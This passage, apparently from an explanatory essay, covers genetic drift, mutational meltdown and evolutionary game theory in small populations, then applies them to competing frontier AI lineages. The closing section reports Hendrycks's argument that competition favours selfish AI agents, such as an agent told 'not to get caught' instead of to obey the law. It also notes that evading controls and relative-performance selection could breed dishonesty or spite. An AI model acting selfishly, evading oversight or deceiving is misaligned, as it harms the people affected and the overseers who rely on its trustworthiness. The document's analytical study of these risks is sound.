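where U is the number of new harmful mutations per individual and λ is the average cost of one copy. With U = 1 and λ = 2.5%, a population with Ne = 100 loses about 0.05% of its fitness per generation, and one with Ne = 1,000 loses about 0.0005%. The loss thus falls with the square of Ne, which is much slower than the exponential fall for a single handicap. This formula leaves out beneficial mutations, so it describes a population that can only get worse.

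### Mutational meltdown

The load calculations so far assume that a population's size stays the same however unfit its members become. Lynch and Gabriel (1990), in *Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations*, noted that earlier models all made this assumption, which rules out extinction. They let the number of survivors depend on fitness and found a feedback loop that they called a mutational meltdown. As harmful mutations accumulate, fewer individuals survive to reproduce. With fewer parents, drift becomes stronger, and the next harmful mutation is more likely to fix. This reduces survival further, until the population goes extinct.

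One simulation modeled asexual populations in an environment that could support at most 32 newborns per generation. A single survivor could have enough offspring to fill the environment. Each newborn had 0.6 new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowered its chance of survival by 2.5%. Both figures were estimates for fruit flies. The average number of mutations per individual rose by 0.45 per generation, only about 25% less than it would have without selection. Extinctions began once average survival fell below 25%, which took about 55 mutations per individual, or 120 generations. Nearly all the populations were extinct within another 150 generations. The timing varied little between runs because it depended on hundreds of small losses.

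Asexual populations are especially vulnerable because of Muller's ratchet. An asexual parent cannot produce offspring with fewer mutations than it has, unless a mutation reverses. If all the individuals with the fewest mutations die without offspring, the minimum number of mutations in the population rises by one. Sexual reproduction can restore the lower number by combining undamaged genes from two parents. In Lynch and Gabriel's simulations, sex extended the average survival time about tenfold in populations of four and a hundredfold in populations of eight.

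Lynch and Gabriel concluded that recombination practically removes the threat once the effective size exceeds about a dozen. Later models, several of them by Lynch, predicted a greater risk. Whitlock and Bürger report that sexual populations with an effective size in the hundreds could die out within a few hundred or a few thousand generations if individuals can produce only a limited number of offspring. An early estimate that only populations below 100 were at risk had assumed unlimited offspring.

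A population starts to shrink when the average individual can no longer replace itself, so a population whose members can leave more offspring can lose more fitness before it shrinks. If each individual could initially leave ten surviving offspring, average fitness has to fall by 90% before this happens, compared with 50% if each could leave only two. At a loss of 0.05% per generation, that takes about 4,600 generations in the first population and 1,400 in the second. Large animals that breed slowly are more like the second population.

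A shrinking population also loses its ability to recover. The chance that a beneficial mutation fixes is roughly proportional to its advantage plus the population's growth rate, which is negative during a decline. If the population shrinks by 1% per generation, a mutation with a 1% advantage has almost no chance of fixing.

### What slows or stops a meltdown

Purging is the removal of harmful variants by selection after a population becomes small. Many harmful variants are recessive, so they do little harm unless an individual has two copies. In a large population, only one individual in 10,000 has two copies of a recessive variant with a 1% share, so selection rarely acts on it. In a small population, parents are often related, so their offspring are more likely to inherit the same variant from both. Selection then acts on the variant more often, and its share falls.

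Purging works well on lethal variants. *Inbreeding depression due to mildly deleterious mutations in finite populations* contrasts them with mildly harmful ones, which accumulate in small populations. Purging also cannot remove variants that are already fixed, because the population has no better alternative left. Whitlock and Bürger conclude that purging is unlikely to raise the fitness of a population that stays small, because new mutations soon restore the load.

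Beneficial mutations can repair some of the damage. The fitness they add per generation is roughly proportional to Ne, while the loss from harmful ones falls with the square of Ne. Gains and losses therefore balance at a critical effective size. Whitlock, Griswold and Peters (2003), in *Compensating for the meltdown*, consider a case in which harmful mutations are 1,000 times as common as beneficial ones, and both kinds change fitness by 2% on average. The critical size is then about 125. If beneficial mutations are ten times rarer, it rises only to about 270. If instead all the effects are ten times smaller, it rises to about 1,250, because drift has more influence over both kinds.

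Whitlock and colleagues estimate that the value for real species is probably in the low hundreds, which usually means thousands of actual individuals. They also say there is almost no data on how common beneficial mutations are or how large their effects tend to be.

These calculations hold the supply of beneficial mutations constant, but it probably grows as a population's fitness falls, as it does in Ohta and Tachida's model. Some mutations are compensatory, meaning that they help only because an earlier harmful mutation has fixed. For example, if a mutation has made an animal too large, any mutation that makes it smaller becomes beneficial. In one model, selection favours an intermediate value for each of d independent traits. Fitness eventually stops falling, and the load settles at about d/(d + 4Ne). With 20 traits, the load is 33% for Ne = 10, 5% for Ne = 100 and 0.5% for Ne = 1,000.

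An experiment with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, supports this. Christina Burch and Lin Chao fixed a harmful mutation in populations of the virus and then kept the populations at effective sizes from 60 to 60,000. Fitness returned to nearly its original level in all but the smallest populations. It rose in several steps, so the viruses had acquired new mutations elsewhere instead of just reversing the first one. But RNA viruses such as φ6 mutate far more often than animals, so an endangered mammal would probably recover much more slowly.

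Compensation can also begin before a harmful mutation has fixed, so a count of harmful mutations can overstate the load. *From Bad to Good* simulated 1,000 RNA molecules that copied themselves without sex. More than half of the initially harmful mutations that fixed had become beneficial before they did so, because later mutations in the same molecule changed their effect. Up to a rate of 0.32 mutations per molecule per generation, populations with higher mutation rates accumulated more harmful mutations but still reached higher fitness. At a rate of 0.95, fitness collapsed.

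Competition based on relative fitness also limits the harm drift can do. A variant's chance of fixing depends on how it compares with its rivals, but the population's survival depends on its total number of offspring. Whitlock and Bürger give the example of a mutation that makes males less attractive to females. Selection works strongly against it while other males lack it. If it fixes anyway, all the males are equally unattractive, but the females still mate and the population produces as many offspring as before.

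Many harmful mutations reduce both competitiveness and the number of offspring. The loss of competitiveness makes them less likely to fix, and because the chance of fixation falls exponentially with the handicap, the drift load can shrink by several orders of magnitude. In the Moran model, fitness is purely relative, so a population of five in which everyone has r = 0.9 still has five members and replaces itself as fast as before. It carries a load relative to the better type, but it does not melt down unless the variant also reduces the number that can survive.

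### Laboratory populations of different sizes

Meltdown is hard to observe because it should take tens or hundreds of generations to show. Lynch and Gabriel looked for evidence in single-celled organisms that researchers had already kept in culture. One was *Paramecium caudatum*, which reproduces by dividing in two and whose laboratory lines eventually die out. In a 1980 study, researchers kept each clone as one or more parallel lines, each passed on through one cell at a time. When a line stopped dividing, they replaced it with a cell from a sister line if they could. Clones kept as one line lasted 142 divisions on average, compared with 238 for three lines, 303 for six and 386 for fifteen.

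With more lines, selection had more to act on, so the theory predicts this trend. A loss of about 0.14% of fitness per division would account for it. Some biologists think instead that the cells have a built-in lifespan. Lynch and Gabriel reply that the share of cells able to divide fell steadily, which does not look like programmed death, but the lifespans alone cannot settle the question.

In *Mutation accumulation in populations of varying size* (2004), Suzanne Estes, Michael Lynch and colleagues disabled a DNA repair gene in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which increased mutation pressure about a hundredfold. They then maintained lines at several population sizes and compared their fitness with that of the ancestral strain. Only the smallest populations lost a large part of their fitness. This suggests that most of the damage in those lines came from severe mutations, which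 selection can remove even in modest populations. But the larger populations declined more than the effects measured in the single-worm lines predicted, so selection probably failed to remove some mildly harmful mutations.

Vaishali Katju, Ulfar Bergthorsson and colleagues (2015) later kept 35 lines of worms with normal DNA repair for 409 generations, with one, ten or 100 worms per generation. In the single-worm lines, the number of offspring fell by 44% and survival by 12%. The lines with ten and 100 worms showed no significant decline. The average harmful mutation in the single-worm lines reduced the number of offspring by about 16%, and the 1/N rule implies that selection can act against a handicap of that size even in a population of ten. The worst mutations that drift is likely to spread in a population of 100 would each carry a handicap of around 1%, and an experiment of this length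 could easily miss their effect.

### Genomes of small wild populations

Researchers usually estimate load in wild animals from DNA. They count variants that are probably harmful, such as those that disable a gene or change a position that has stayed the same across many species. These counts are a substitute for measuring fitness directly, and how they change depends on how long the population has been small.

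Common wall lizards from Italy founded populations in Ohio that passed through bottlenecks. *Surviving the Squeeze* (2026) reports that the average frequency of gene-disabling mutations was 0.69 in the Italian population, 0.70 to 0.71 in Cincinnati and 0.75 in the more recently founded Columbus population. This is weak evidence of growing load, because a bottleneck eliminates many rare variants and leaves the common ones, which raises the average frequency of those that remain even if selection has not changed. The number of gene-disabling mutations per lizard was lower in Columbus.

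The Stewart Island population of the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, was already small and isolated before the species' recent collapse. *Population genomics of the critically endangered kākāpō* (2021) estimated that mainland birds carried about 1.1 times the genetic load of Stewart Island birds. The difference was greatest at the positions where mutations are likely to do the most harm, as expected after purging.

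A total count of harmful variants can be misleading, because a recessive variant does its full harm when an animal carries two copies, whereas the harm from a single copy can be masked. *Genomic Evidence for the Purging of Deleterious Genetic Variation* (2024) reports that North Atlantic right whales have a total load similar to that of two more numerous species, the southern right whale and the bowhead, but carry more of it in two copies.

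Rising seas isolated a group of woolly mammoths on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, about 10,000 years ago, and the group died out about 4,000 years ago. *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* (Rogers and Slatkin, 2017) compared one late Wrangel mammoth with a mainland mammoth that lived 45,000 years ago, when the effective population size was more than 43 times larger. The Wrangel mammoth had more deletions, including more that affected genes, and more mutations that cut proteins short. Rogers and Slatkin described this as consistent with a genomic meltdown, in which harmful mutations build up by drift in a small population. However, one genome from each population is a small sample.

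Marianne Dehasque, Love Dalén and colleagues (2024) analysed 21 mammoth genomes in *Temporal dynamics of woolly mammoth genome erosion prior to extinction*. They estimated that the island population started with at most eight animals and grew to 200–300 within about 20 generations. Over the next 6,000 years, mildly harmful mutations accumulated while highly harmful ones became rarer, as expected if drift and purging acted together. A meltdown should have caused a long decline, but the population stayed stable until shortly before it disappeared. Drift probably did increase the genetic load, but something else may have caused the extinction.

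The vaquita, a small porpoise in Mexico's Gulf of California, has a similar genetic history, but the threat to it is better known. Fishing nets have reduced it to about ten animals. Jacqueline Robinson, Christopher Kyriazis and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 20 vaquitas and reported in *The critically endangered vaquita is not doomed to extinction by inbreeding depression* (2022) that the species had been naturally rare for a very long time, with an effective size of a few thousand, and had few harmful variants left that inbreeding could expose. In their simulations, which included the effects of harmful mutations, the species died out in 6% of runs if deaths in nets stopped, 27% if they fell by 90%, and 62% if they fell by 80%.

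## Cooperators and defectors in small populations

Most of the calculations so far gave a variant the same relative fitness whether it was rare or common. But the fitness of many traits depends on how common they are, which biologists call frequency-dependent fitness. For example, an animal that shares food raises the fitness of its neighbors, so how well sharers and non-sharers do depends on how many sharers there are. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory to study frequency-dependent fitness. The theory treats each encounter as a game in which an individual's payoff depends on both players' strategies, and individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring.

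### The donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a larger benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. Two cooperators gain b − c each, and two defectors gain nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. A player therefore does better by c if it defects, whatever its partner does.

Suppose that i of the N individuals in a population are cooperators, and that everyone meets everyone else equally often. A cooperator receives help from the other i − 1 cooperators, and a defector receives help from all i. Their average payoffs per encounter are

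cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

defector: b·i/(N − 1).

The cooperator's disadvantage is therefore c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are. The term b/(N − 1) appears because a cooperator cannot receive its own help, all of which goes to its competitors. Each competitor gets a quarter of that help in a population of five, but a negligible share in a large population.

Payoffs can be conveniently converted into fitness using fitness = e^(w × payoff), where w is the intensity of selection. Fitness is then always positive, and relative fitness depends only on the difference between the payoffs. Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008) showed in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity* that this choice gives exact results for any intensity of selection. Since the cooperator's payoff disadvantage is constant, its relative fitness is too, and the Moran formula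 for constant fitness applies.

In a population of five with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, a cooperator's disadvantage is 1 + 3/4 = 1.75, so its relative fitness is e^(−0.175), or 0.839.

| Population size N | Cooperator's payoff disadvantage | Chance that a lone cooperator takes over | Neutral chance | Chance that a lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.137 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.051 | 0.1 | 0.170 |
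| 20 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.000004 | 0.01 | 0.098 |

A small population helps cooperators by strengthening drift, but hurts them by increasing the relative disadvantage of helping. If the disadvantage were only c, a lone cooperator would take over a population of five with probability 0.162 instead of 0.137. Drift always has the larger effect in this game, so a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a smaller population. If b were 30 instead of 3, the chance in a population of five would fall from 0.137 to 0.019. More generous help makes a takeover by cooperators less likely, even though a population of cooperators would then be much better off.

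If mutation turns each type into the other equally often, then in the long run a population of five consists entirely of cooperators about a third of the time, and a population of 100 about 0.004% of the time. Small populations make selection against cooperation less effective, but they do not favour cooperation in this game, because a lone cooperator always does worse than a neutral variant.

The same numbers apply if individuals copy each other's behaviour instead of reproducing. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes a model of imitation in which a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with someone else's and copies that individual's strategy with a probability that rises smoothly as the other's payoff increases relative to its own. In the population of five, a defector who looks at a cooperator copies it 46% of the time, and a cooperator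 who looks at a defector copies it 54% of the time. A lone cooperator's strategy again takes over with probability 0.137. The exact conversion from payoff to fitness also matters little. If fitness is 0.9 + 0.1 × payoff, another common choice, the probability is 0.134.

### When helping is free

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) isolates the effect of helping competitors. In one example, strategy A gives every partner a payoff of 3 and strategy B gives every partner a payoff of 1, and giving does not reduce either strategy's own payoff. The two strategies do equally well in an infinite population. In a finite population of size N, with fitness equal to payoff, a single A individual takes over with probability 1/(2N) and a single B individual with probability 3/(2N).

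The more generous strategy is therefore half as likely to take over as a neutral variant, even in a population of a million. A's payoff disadvantage shrinks as the population grows, but the smallest disadvantage that selection can act on, about 1/N, shrinks at the same rate.

In a small population, a strategy can lose even if it earns more than its rival against every opponent. In another of their examples, A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A lone A in a population of five meets only Bs, so its average payoff is 1.02. Each B meets the A once and the other Bs three times, so its average is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 1.5. The lone A takes over with probability 0.106, compared with 0.287 for a lone B among four As.

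Selection favours B up to a population of 21. The population must exceed 50 for A to be more likely than a neutral variant to take over, and must reach 102 for a lone A to have a higher payoff than the Bs around it. Taylor and colleagues describe B's behaviour as "spiteful", since B does better in small populations by giving its competitors less. In a population of two, selection depends only on which player earns more when A meets B.

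These reversals occur only when individuals compete with the same few others they help. The model would not fit a small group whose members mainly compete with outsiders.

### Coordination games and the barrier to a rare type

In the donation game, a cooperator is at the same disadvantage whatever share of the population cooperates. In a coordination game, each type does better the more common it is, so a rare type has to spread against selection until it reaches a certain share of the population, after which selection favors it.

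The donation game becomes a coordination game if the same partners meet repeatedly and some players reciprocate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose each pair plays four rounds with b = 3 and c = 1. Two tit-for-tat players earn 8 each. Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and then stops helping, while the defector earns 3. Two defectors earn nothing.

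In an infinite population, tit-for-tat players and constant defectors do equally well when tit-for-tat players make up one sixth of the population. Below that share, selection eliminates the tit-for-tat players. A single mutant's share is practically zero, so constant defection looks safe from invasion.

In a finite population of N individuals, tit-for-tat breaks even with defection at (N + 8)/6 copies. With ten individuals, that is three copies, which a single copy can grow to by chance. The table uses w = 0.1 and the total payoff from the four rounds.

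| Population size N | Break-even number of tit-for-tat players | Chance that a lone one takes over | Compared with a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.188 | 94% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.112 | 112% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 0.068 | 136% |
| 50 | 9.7 | 0.031 | 154% |
| 100 | 18 | 0.013 | 134% |
| 1,000 | 168 | 0.000002 | 0.2% |

In a population of 100, selection works against tit-for-tat until it has 18 copies, then favors it. Starting from a single player, the strategy reaches 18 copies 2.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a neutral variant. From there it takes over 46% of the time, compared with 18% for a neutral variant. Its overall chance of taking over is therefore about 1.3%, compared with 1% for a neutral variant. In a population of 1,000, it has to reach 168 copies against selection, and almost never does.

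Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues found in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) that tit-for-tat players do best in populations of intermediate size. They studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In very small populations, helping a competitor puts the helper at too great a disadvantage. In very large ones, selection against a rare cooperator is too strong for chance to overcome.

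In small populations, pairs also have to interact for longer before selection favours tit-for-tat over defection. In the paper's example, each player scores 3 per round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Weak selection then favours tit-for-tat replacing defection if pairs play more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than three in a large population.

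### The one-third rule

For weak selection, a simple rule shows when a lone individual's strategy is more likely to take over than a neutral variant. Let D(i) be its payoff advantage when it has i copies, which is negative below the barrier. The chance of takeover is

F(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·D(1)) + e^(−w·[D(1) + D(2)]) + …),

where the last term contains all the advantages up to D(N − 1). If every D(i) is zero, the denominator is N and the chance is 1/N.

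When w is small, each e^(−z) is close to 1 − z. D(1) appears in N − 1 of the terms, D(2) in N − 2, and so on down to D(N − 1), which appears once. The denominator is therefore about

N − w · [(N − 1)·D(1) + (N − 2)·D(2) + … + D(N − 1)].

The strategy is more likely to take over than a neutral variant if the sum in brackets is positive. Advantages at low counts have more weight because a strategy has to pass through low counts to reach high ones. The weighted average count is (N + 1)/3. Since D(i) rises linearly, the sum is positive when D is positive at that count, so the barrier has to be below (N + 1)/3 copies. In a large population, this is about one third of the population.

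In the four-round game, the barrier of (N + 8)/6 copies is below (N + 1)/3 only if N is greater than 6, which matches the table. *Mean-potential law in evolutionary games* (Nałęcz-Jawecki, 2018) derives the one-third rule from a more general law about random walks with two end points.

A strategy with a barrier below one third can still be unlikely to take over. Even in a population of 50, the tit-for-tat player in the table fails 97% of the time. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the rule also requires N × w to be much less than 1. In a population of 1,000 with w = 0.1, the product is 100, and tit-for-tat almost never takes over although its barrier is only one sixth. The rule is also specific to two-player games. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes that when more players interact at once, the position of the barrier is no longer enough to determine whether selection favors a takeover.

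If the barrier is between one third and one half, each type is less likely than a neutral variant to replace the other, but the newcomer is more likely to replace the resident than the resident is to replace the newcomer. With rare mutations, the population would spend more of its time with the newcomer's strategy, even though selection opposes replacement in either direction.

Adding a third strategy can undo the success of tit-for-tat. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, included players who always cooperate and found that the population cycled among the three strategies. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same when no defectors are around, so unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat players by drift. Defectors can then invade more easily, because in the four-round game a lone defector takes over with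 probability 0.519 among four unconditional cooperators, compared with 0.154 among four tit-for-tat players.

### Stability in a finite population

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if selection eliminates any rival that is rare enough. The standard definition assumes an infinite population, where a rare rival can never reach the barrier by luck. Nowak and colleagues proposed a definition for a population of size N. Strategy B is stable against A if

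1. a single A among Bs has lower fitness than the Bs, and
2. a single A takes over with probability below 1/N.

In an infinite population, defection is stable against tit-for-tat in the four-round game. With ten individuals and w = 0.1, defection meets the first condition for stability, because selection opposes the initial spread of a lone tit-for-tat player. It fails the second because that player takes over with probability 0.112, above the 0.1 expected without selection. A strategy that is stable in an infinite population can therefore be unstable in a small one.

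A strategy that is unstable in an infinite population can be stable in a small one. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A does better against either opponent, so B is not stable in an infinite population. In a population of 21 or fewer, however, B is stable and A is not.

Nowak and colleagues show that in large populations, a strategy must be stable in the standard sense to meet their definition. When selection is weak, its rival must also be at a disadvantage until the rival makes up more than one third of the population.

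The test only compares a rival's chance of taking over with that of a neutral variant, which is high in a small population. A strategy that passes can therefore still be replaced, and one that fails may be unlikely to be replaced soon. Defection passes at every population size in the one-shot donation game, yet a lone cooperator takes over a population of five 13.7% of the time.

How well a large population protects a strategy also depends on the rival. If the strategy earns more against itself than the rival earns against it, then for fixed payoffs and a fixed intensity of selection, the chance that the rival replaces it falls to zero as N grows. But at any given N, a rival could in principle earn so much against its own kind that it is almost certain to take over once it has two copies. Its chance of takeover is then about the chance that it gains a second copy before it loses the first,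 which under weak selection is close to one half, however large the population is.

In some games, each type does better when it is rare, so an infinite population settles into a stable mixture. A finite population must eventually lose one type, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with the population size N. The probability that each type eventually wins therefore has little practical use for large populations, which will almost always still contain both.

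### Cooperators who enlarge the population

The Moran model fixes population size, so a group of five cooperators earning 2 each in the donation game can grow no larger than a group of five defectors earning nothing. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016) let population size vary in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*. They modelled producers, which release a substance that helps everyone nearby reproduce, and non-producers, which use the substance without making it. Producing it lowers an individual's baseline birth rate by a fraction ε. Crowding causes deaths, so a population of either type alone settles around a certain size, which is larger for producers.

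Without chance in births and deaths, non-producers would always win, because they reproduce faster in any mixture. With chance, the size of the resident population also matters. Suppose production doesn't slow reproduction, and the population settles at about 150 if everyone is a producer and about 100 if no one is. Every individual is then equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population, so a lone producer among non-producers takes over with probability about 1/100, and a lone non-producer among producers with probability about 1/150. Producers have better odds because their own population is larger and so harder to take over.

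A small cost reduces this advantage but does not remove it immediately. Let N_C be the number of producers that can live alone and N_D the number of non-producers, both calculated without the cost. The condition that Constable and colleagues derive for producers to keep the better odds can be written as

ε < ln(N_C/N_D) / N_D.

The cost has to be below 0.4% for populations of 150 and 100, and below 0.04% for populations of 1,500 and 1,000. Both limits are less than half of 1/N_D, so in this example the reversal happens only when the cost is small enough for drift to matter more than selection.

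Dividing a population into many small patches makes the condition easier to meet. If individuals rarely move and the substance does not spread between patches, each patch usually contains one type. Producer patches are harder to take over, and they send out more migrants because they contain more individuals. The highest cost producers can bear then doubles, to about 0.8% in the example. The limit depends on patch size, so it still applies when the total population is very large. In the simulations, the advantage weakened as movement increased and disappeared when individuals or the substance moved too freely.

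The result depends on several other conditions:

- **The resident type has settled at its usual numbers.** If a well-mixed population starts far from its steady state with equal numbers of both types, the type with the higher birth rate is more likely to win. With no cost, the two types have equal chances.
- **Numbers adjust quickly.** The total population has to respond to crowding much faster than the shares of the two types change.
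- **The approximation holds.** The derivation assumes fairly large populations, although the effect is strongest in small ones. Simulations agreed well with the formula over the range that Constable and colleagues tested, but it may be less accurate for a handful of individuals.

Yeast may be a real example. Some cells make invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell, and others use the resulting sugar without making the enzyme. Constable and colleagues conclude that the reversal is unrealistic in well-mixed yeast cultures, because the populations are far too large, but could occur when yeast grows on a surface. In an earlier experiment on agar plates, non-producers that started at 1% of the population became undetectable after about 800 generations. This fits the model, but it does not show that noise in population size was the cause. Cooperators on a surface also tend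 to live next to their own offspring and so receive more of the help, which can protect them without this noise.

The model also leaves out new mutations. Constable and colleagues acknowledge that a larger population is harder to take over but produces more mutants. If every individual is equally likely to mutate and production costs nothing, these effects cancel exactly. A population of 150 producers generates 1.5 times as many mutants as one of 100 non-producers, but each mutant is two thirds as likely to take over. In a well-mixed population, any cost of production would then favour non-producers in the long run, even when a single producer is more likely to take over than a single non-producer.

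## Frontier AI models as a population

The formulas for drift and selection can apply to anything that reproduces with heritable differences, if individuals compete for a limited number of places and luck affects which ones reproduce. AI models meet all these conditions in some sense. A developer's next model usually inherits data, code and training methods from the last one, so traits tend to carry over. Models from different developers differ, and they compete for limited chips, money and customers. Luck matters too, because an expensive training run can fail or a rival can release a similar model a week earlier.

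*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models. The hard part of treating frontier models as a population is deciding what counts as an individual, because the population size, N, could be five or several million depending on the answer.

### Matching the terms

| Term | Closest match among AI models | Where the match is loose |
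|---|---|---|
| Individual | A lineage of models, usually one developer's | For some traits, a customised version or a running copy is the better unit |
| Birth | A successor, a fine-tune (a model adjusted by further training) or a rival's imitation | An imitation may copy one trait and leave the rest |
| Death | Retirement without a successor, or the developer's exit or acquisition | The buyer may carry on parts of an acquired lineage |
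| Fitness | Expected number of successors and imitations | Computing power, users and revenue are only indicators of it |
| Mutation | A change in design | Most changes are deliberate |

Revenue and user numbers measure a lineage's current size, while fitness concerns the offspring it leaves. Size and fitness are linked, because revenue pays for the next training run and rivals tend to imitate whatever sells. But a model with most of the world's users leaves no offspring if its developer goes bankrupt and nobody copies the design.

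Because imitation counts as birth, a variant can take over while every company survives. If one of five developers shortens its safety tests to release models sooner, and the other four gradually do the same, short tests have replaced long ones. The imitation model in the section on cooperators and defectors gave the same chance of takeover as ordinary reproduction, so the same mathematics applies here.

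A developer can also merge the weights of two models, which gives the merged model two parents. The Moran model has one parent per birth, so it cannot describe a merged model's ancestry. It can still describe how a single trait spreads if each merged model inherits that trait from only one parent, much as geneticists track one gene through a sexually reproducing population.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) points out that mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an advanced AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it. The fixation formula still applies once a variant exists, however it arose, but deliberate design changes how often each kind of variant arises. It also allows developers to reverse a takeover if they notice the trait and want to remove it.

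### Why a million copies are not a population of a million

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies. These copies are more like the cells of one body than members of a population. They share the same weights and have no offspring, and the developer does not pick parents from among them when it trains a successor.

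Large populations drift less only because independent chance events average out. If five developers each run 200,000 copies of a model, there are a million copies in total, but a change in one developer's training method affects 200,000 of them at once, so there are only five independent draws. By the 1/N rule, selection therefore becomes effective against a handicap only when it reaches around 20%, rather than one in a million.

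Copies of one model can also fail together. Hammond and colleagues warn that markets could become much more unstable if a handful of frontier models make decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents, because agents with similar strategies may all buy or sell at once.

What counts as one individual in the population depends on where the trait is stored. If a trait comes from the base model's weights and fine-tuning doesn't change it, a thousand fine-tunes of one open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download) count as one individual for that trait. If fine-tuning sets the trait, each fine-tune counts separately. A trait stored in an agent's prompt or memory can differ between copies that have identical weights. If agents pass such a trait on, each agent counts as an individual.

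Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when a group of running agents has become a population in its own right. An assessor would look for five properties:

- Agents can replicate or create new instances autonomously.
- Prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of added weights), tools, code or policies persist and pass to later agents.
- Something produces variation, such as self-modification, fine-tuning or merging.
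- Rewards, benchmarks, market performance or the ability to evade controls create selection.
- Agents can act on their surroundings through browsers, cloud resources or other systems.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of these components. These records would also help to estimate N, because they would show which agents descend from which.

### How many lineages compete

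The number of frontier lineages depends on how far a developer can trail the best model and still count. By a rough count in October 2026, five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) train general-purpose models at or near the frontier. Adding four Chinese developers of leading open-weight models (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi) gives nine. A strict cutoff could leave as few as three.

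The 1/N threshold is 33% for three lineages, 20% for five and 11% for nine. The choice of cutoff therefore changes the threshold by up to a factor of three, which is small compared with the difference between nine lineages and a million.

Counting one lineage per developer is also a simplification. A company may develop several models that share little, which would raise the number of lineages. If most developers copy the same leader, the effective population size falls, as it did in the earlier example of ten individuals with a single dominant parent.

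### Hendrycks: competition favors selfish AIs

Most writing about evolution among AI models is about selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures, and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, even if nobody designs them that way.

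In one of Hendrycks's examples, companies of the future give AI agents open-ended goals and constraints on how to reach them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will generally perform better. Companies that insist on strict constraints lose business, and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

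In this account the less safe type is fitter, with r above 1, so it does not need chance to take over. The argument does not involve population size. Hendrycks emphasizes the number of generations, because AI generations could eventually last minutes, leaving plenty of time for selection to act. But shorter generations speed up drift by the same factor. In a population of five, one of two similar variants will usually take over by chance within a few generations, whether a generation lasts a year or a minute.

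His scenario does suggest a large N for some traits, because most of the variation in it comes from the many companies that adapt agents to their own needs. Selection among thousands of customised agents could act on small differences, but it would have much less power over a trait that all those agents inherit from a few base models.

### Selection pressures in training and use

Hammond and colleagues treat competition as one of several ways in which AI agents could acquire bad traits. They define selection pressures as forces that determine which characteristics thrive and which disappear as systems evolve. They consider gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to score better on a training objective, the most important selection pressure today. Developers and users also discard models that perform poorly after release, and they suggest that this could matter more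 in future.

Gradient descent shapes each model before it competes with others. In this analogy, it corresponds to mutation because it determines which variants arise. A developer that trains on a flawed objective can produce the same bad trait repeatedly, and selection between developers would then have to remove it each time.

According to the report, selection for relative performance may produce aggression, dishonesty or spite, because one agent's loss is then another's gain. The same was true of the donation game in small populations, where helping a partner also meant helping a competitor.

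Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) as evidence that models respond differently to selection. Groups of agents based on Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini played a repeated game in which cooperation benefits the group, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. The Claude groups cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. The GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini groups were often below 60%. Each group contained only one kind of model, so the strategies passed between agents evolved, but the three models did not compete with each other for survival. The experiment used five random seeds, and the models are now old.

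Hammond and colleagues also call the intensity of selection crucial for predicting outcomes. For AI agents, this means how quickly agents adopt successful behavior from their peers, or how quickly users and developers adopt and discard agents. It corresponds to w in the earlier game models. Researchers can measure it, but the value is typically specific to one population and setting, so experiments on people or small groups of agents would not show how strong selection is among competing developers.

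### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

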